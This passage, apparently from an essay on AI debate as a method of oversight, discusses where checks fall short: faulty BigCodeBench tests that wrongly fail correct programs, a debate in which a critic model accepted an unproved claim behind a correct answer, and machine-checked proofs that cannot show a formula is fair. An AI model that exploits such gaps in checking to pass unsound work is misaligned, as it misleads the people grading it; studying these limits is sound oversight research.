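She also cannot learn from the checker whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Elasky and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic tests of programs. They used AI models to review the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set, and the first review found faults in 646 of them. One task's test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, "txt", which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names. The judge correctly approved both programs,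 but the test marked them as wrong.

Checking only the final answer can also miss a flaw in the argument. In a trial debate about a mathematics problem, the proposer's answer was correct, but the argument for it depended on a claim the proposer had not proved. The critic accepted that claim without testing it. Anyone grading only the answer would have counted the debate as a success.

Suppose the council in the example divides the cost of the foundations with a program, and has a machine-checked proof that the program follows the official formula. The residents can leave the proof to the checker, however long it is. They still need to understand the formula, because the proof does not show that it is fair, and they can only dispute the formula if someone explains it to them.
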